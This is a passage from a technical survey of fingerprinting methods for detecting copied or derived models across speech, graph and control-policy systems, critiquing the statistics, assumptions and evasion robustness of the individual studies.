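Voice-cloning models read a text aloud in the voice of a short recording. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses two speakers with similar voices and alters a recording of the first so that the source model imitates the second. The examiner sends the altered recording to the suspect model with several random texts and checks which speaker each result resembles more. Across five systems, models derived from the source produced the second speaker's voice in 96.4% of queries on average, and unrelated models did so in 5.8%. After ten kinds of audio processing and six kinds of change to the model, the rate for derived models stayed above 58%.

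The step from single queries to a verdict is less convincing. Yue and colleagues assume that an unrelated model produces the target voice half the time, and they accept 14 hits out of 20 as proof at the 5% level. But a fair coin lands heads at least 14 times in 20 flips 5.8% of the time, so the threshold should be 15. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 4.7% for the whole test. If each query were an independent trial with a 5.8% chance of a false hit, 14 hits out of 20 would almost never happen. Either the errors cluster in a few models or recordings, or the 4.7% reflects the coin-flip assumption more than the measured hit rate.

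Yue and colleagues also assume that the thief keeps the speaker encoder, which turns a recording into a numerical description of the voice. They argue that replacing it would take nearly as many resources as training a new model. But the owner designs the altered recording entirely around this encoder, so an honest developer's otherwise independent model might also match if it used the same one.

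Graph neural networks have a different problem, because a stolen copy's outputs may not be directly comparable with the original's. Such a network takes a set of connected items, such as people linked by friendships, and returns an embedding for each item. A thief can train a new network to imitate these embeddings and then rotate or stretch them, or add dimensions. The altered embeddings remain just as useful, but comparing them directly with the original ones no longer reveals the copying.

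Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, compare how the embeddings react to small changes instead. They look for stationary points, inputs where nudging one item's features in a particular direction leaves its embedding almost unchanged. If the original embedding doesn't move, a rotated or stretched version of it doesn't move either. For an embedding $h$, a nudge of size $\delta$ in direction $w$ causes a relative change of

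$$q = \frac{\|h(x + \delta w) - h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

The examiner divides the suspect's average $q$ at the source's stationary points by its average $q$ at random points. If the averages are 0.2% at the stationary points and 10% at the random points, the ratio is 0.02, which suggests a copy. For an independent network, the averages might be 9% and 10%, giving a ratio of 0.9.

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti prove that the test works under certain assumptions and report that it was accurate on 14 datasets with five architectures. The proof assumes that independent networks have sufficiently different stationary points, which is what a uniqueness test should establish. But the owner can check this by training several independent networks on the same data, which Nandakumar and Chakrabarti recommend for setting the threshold. The proof also assumes that the thief's imitation error is much smaller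 than the nudge. A host who knew the method could violate that assumption by adding a little noise to every embedding, perhaps without making the embeddings much less useful.

A control policy, which chooses the actions of a robot or a game-playing agent, is harder to test because every action affects what the agent sees next. Two copies that differ in a single action can soon face different situations. *FLARE* (2023) proposes adding a fixed pattern, or mask, to what the agent observes and checking how it reacts. The agent must still be able to complete its task during the test. *FLARE* also considers a host who knows the whole procedure and forges a competing fingerprint. It relies on timestamps to settle the dispute, and these have the same limits as in disputes over classifiers.

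*LiteGuard* (2026) proposes a task-agnostic way of making probes. A general method would save work, but each kind of system would still need its own independent models and list of likely alterations. Both should be easy to get for models that make predictions from tables of data, since many of these models take little compute to train. Video is likely to be much harder; Zhao and colleagues plan to extend SIF to it and expect consistency over time to cause new problems.

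### Which findings carry over

The five 2026 studies that report test results differ greatly in how many independent models they used and how hard the simulated host tried to evade detection.

| System | Study | Unrelated models in the tests | Strongest countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image, intrinsic | Huang and colleagues | four small matched models; a few full-sized ones | existing techniques for restoring variety |
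| Text-to-image, embedded | Qi and colleagues | 11 unmarked models | weight changes aimed at the signal |
| Vision-language | Zhao and colleagues | four per source | filtering of suspicious questions and answers |
| Speech | Yue and colleagues | drawn from five systems | audio tools that remove hidden alterations |
| Graph | Nandakumar and Chakrabarti | networks with five architectures | transformed embeddings |

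Only Qi and colleagues let the host change the weights specifically to remove the signal under test. Most of the other countermeasures are general tools or were designed against older fingerprints. The results are therefore better evidence that fingerprints survive ordinary changes than that they would survive a determined thief.

The most useful idea to carry over from image classifiers is to look for behaviour that the task doesn't determine, such as a classifier's mistakes, an image generator's collapsing prompts or a graph network's stationary points. Fingerprints also seem to generally survive mild compression of the weights, since 8-bit storage did little damage in any of the image and vision-language tests.

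False-positive rates measured on classifiers don't carry over to other kinds of model, because they don't reflect how often two independent image generators memorize the same picture or two speech models use the same encoder. Image and audio probes can also fail because services routinely resize, compress or filter what users send, a problem that text probes mostly avoid. Before relying on a probe, an owner should put it through that processing and check that the source model still responds.
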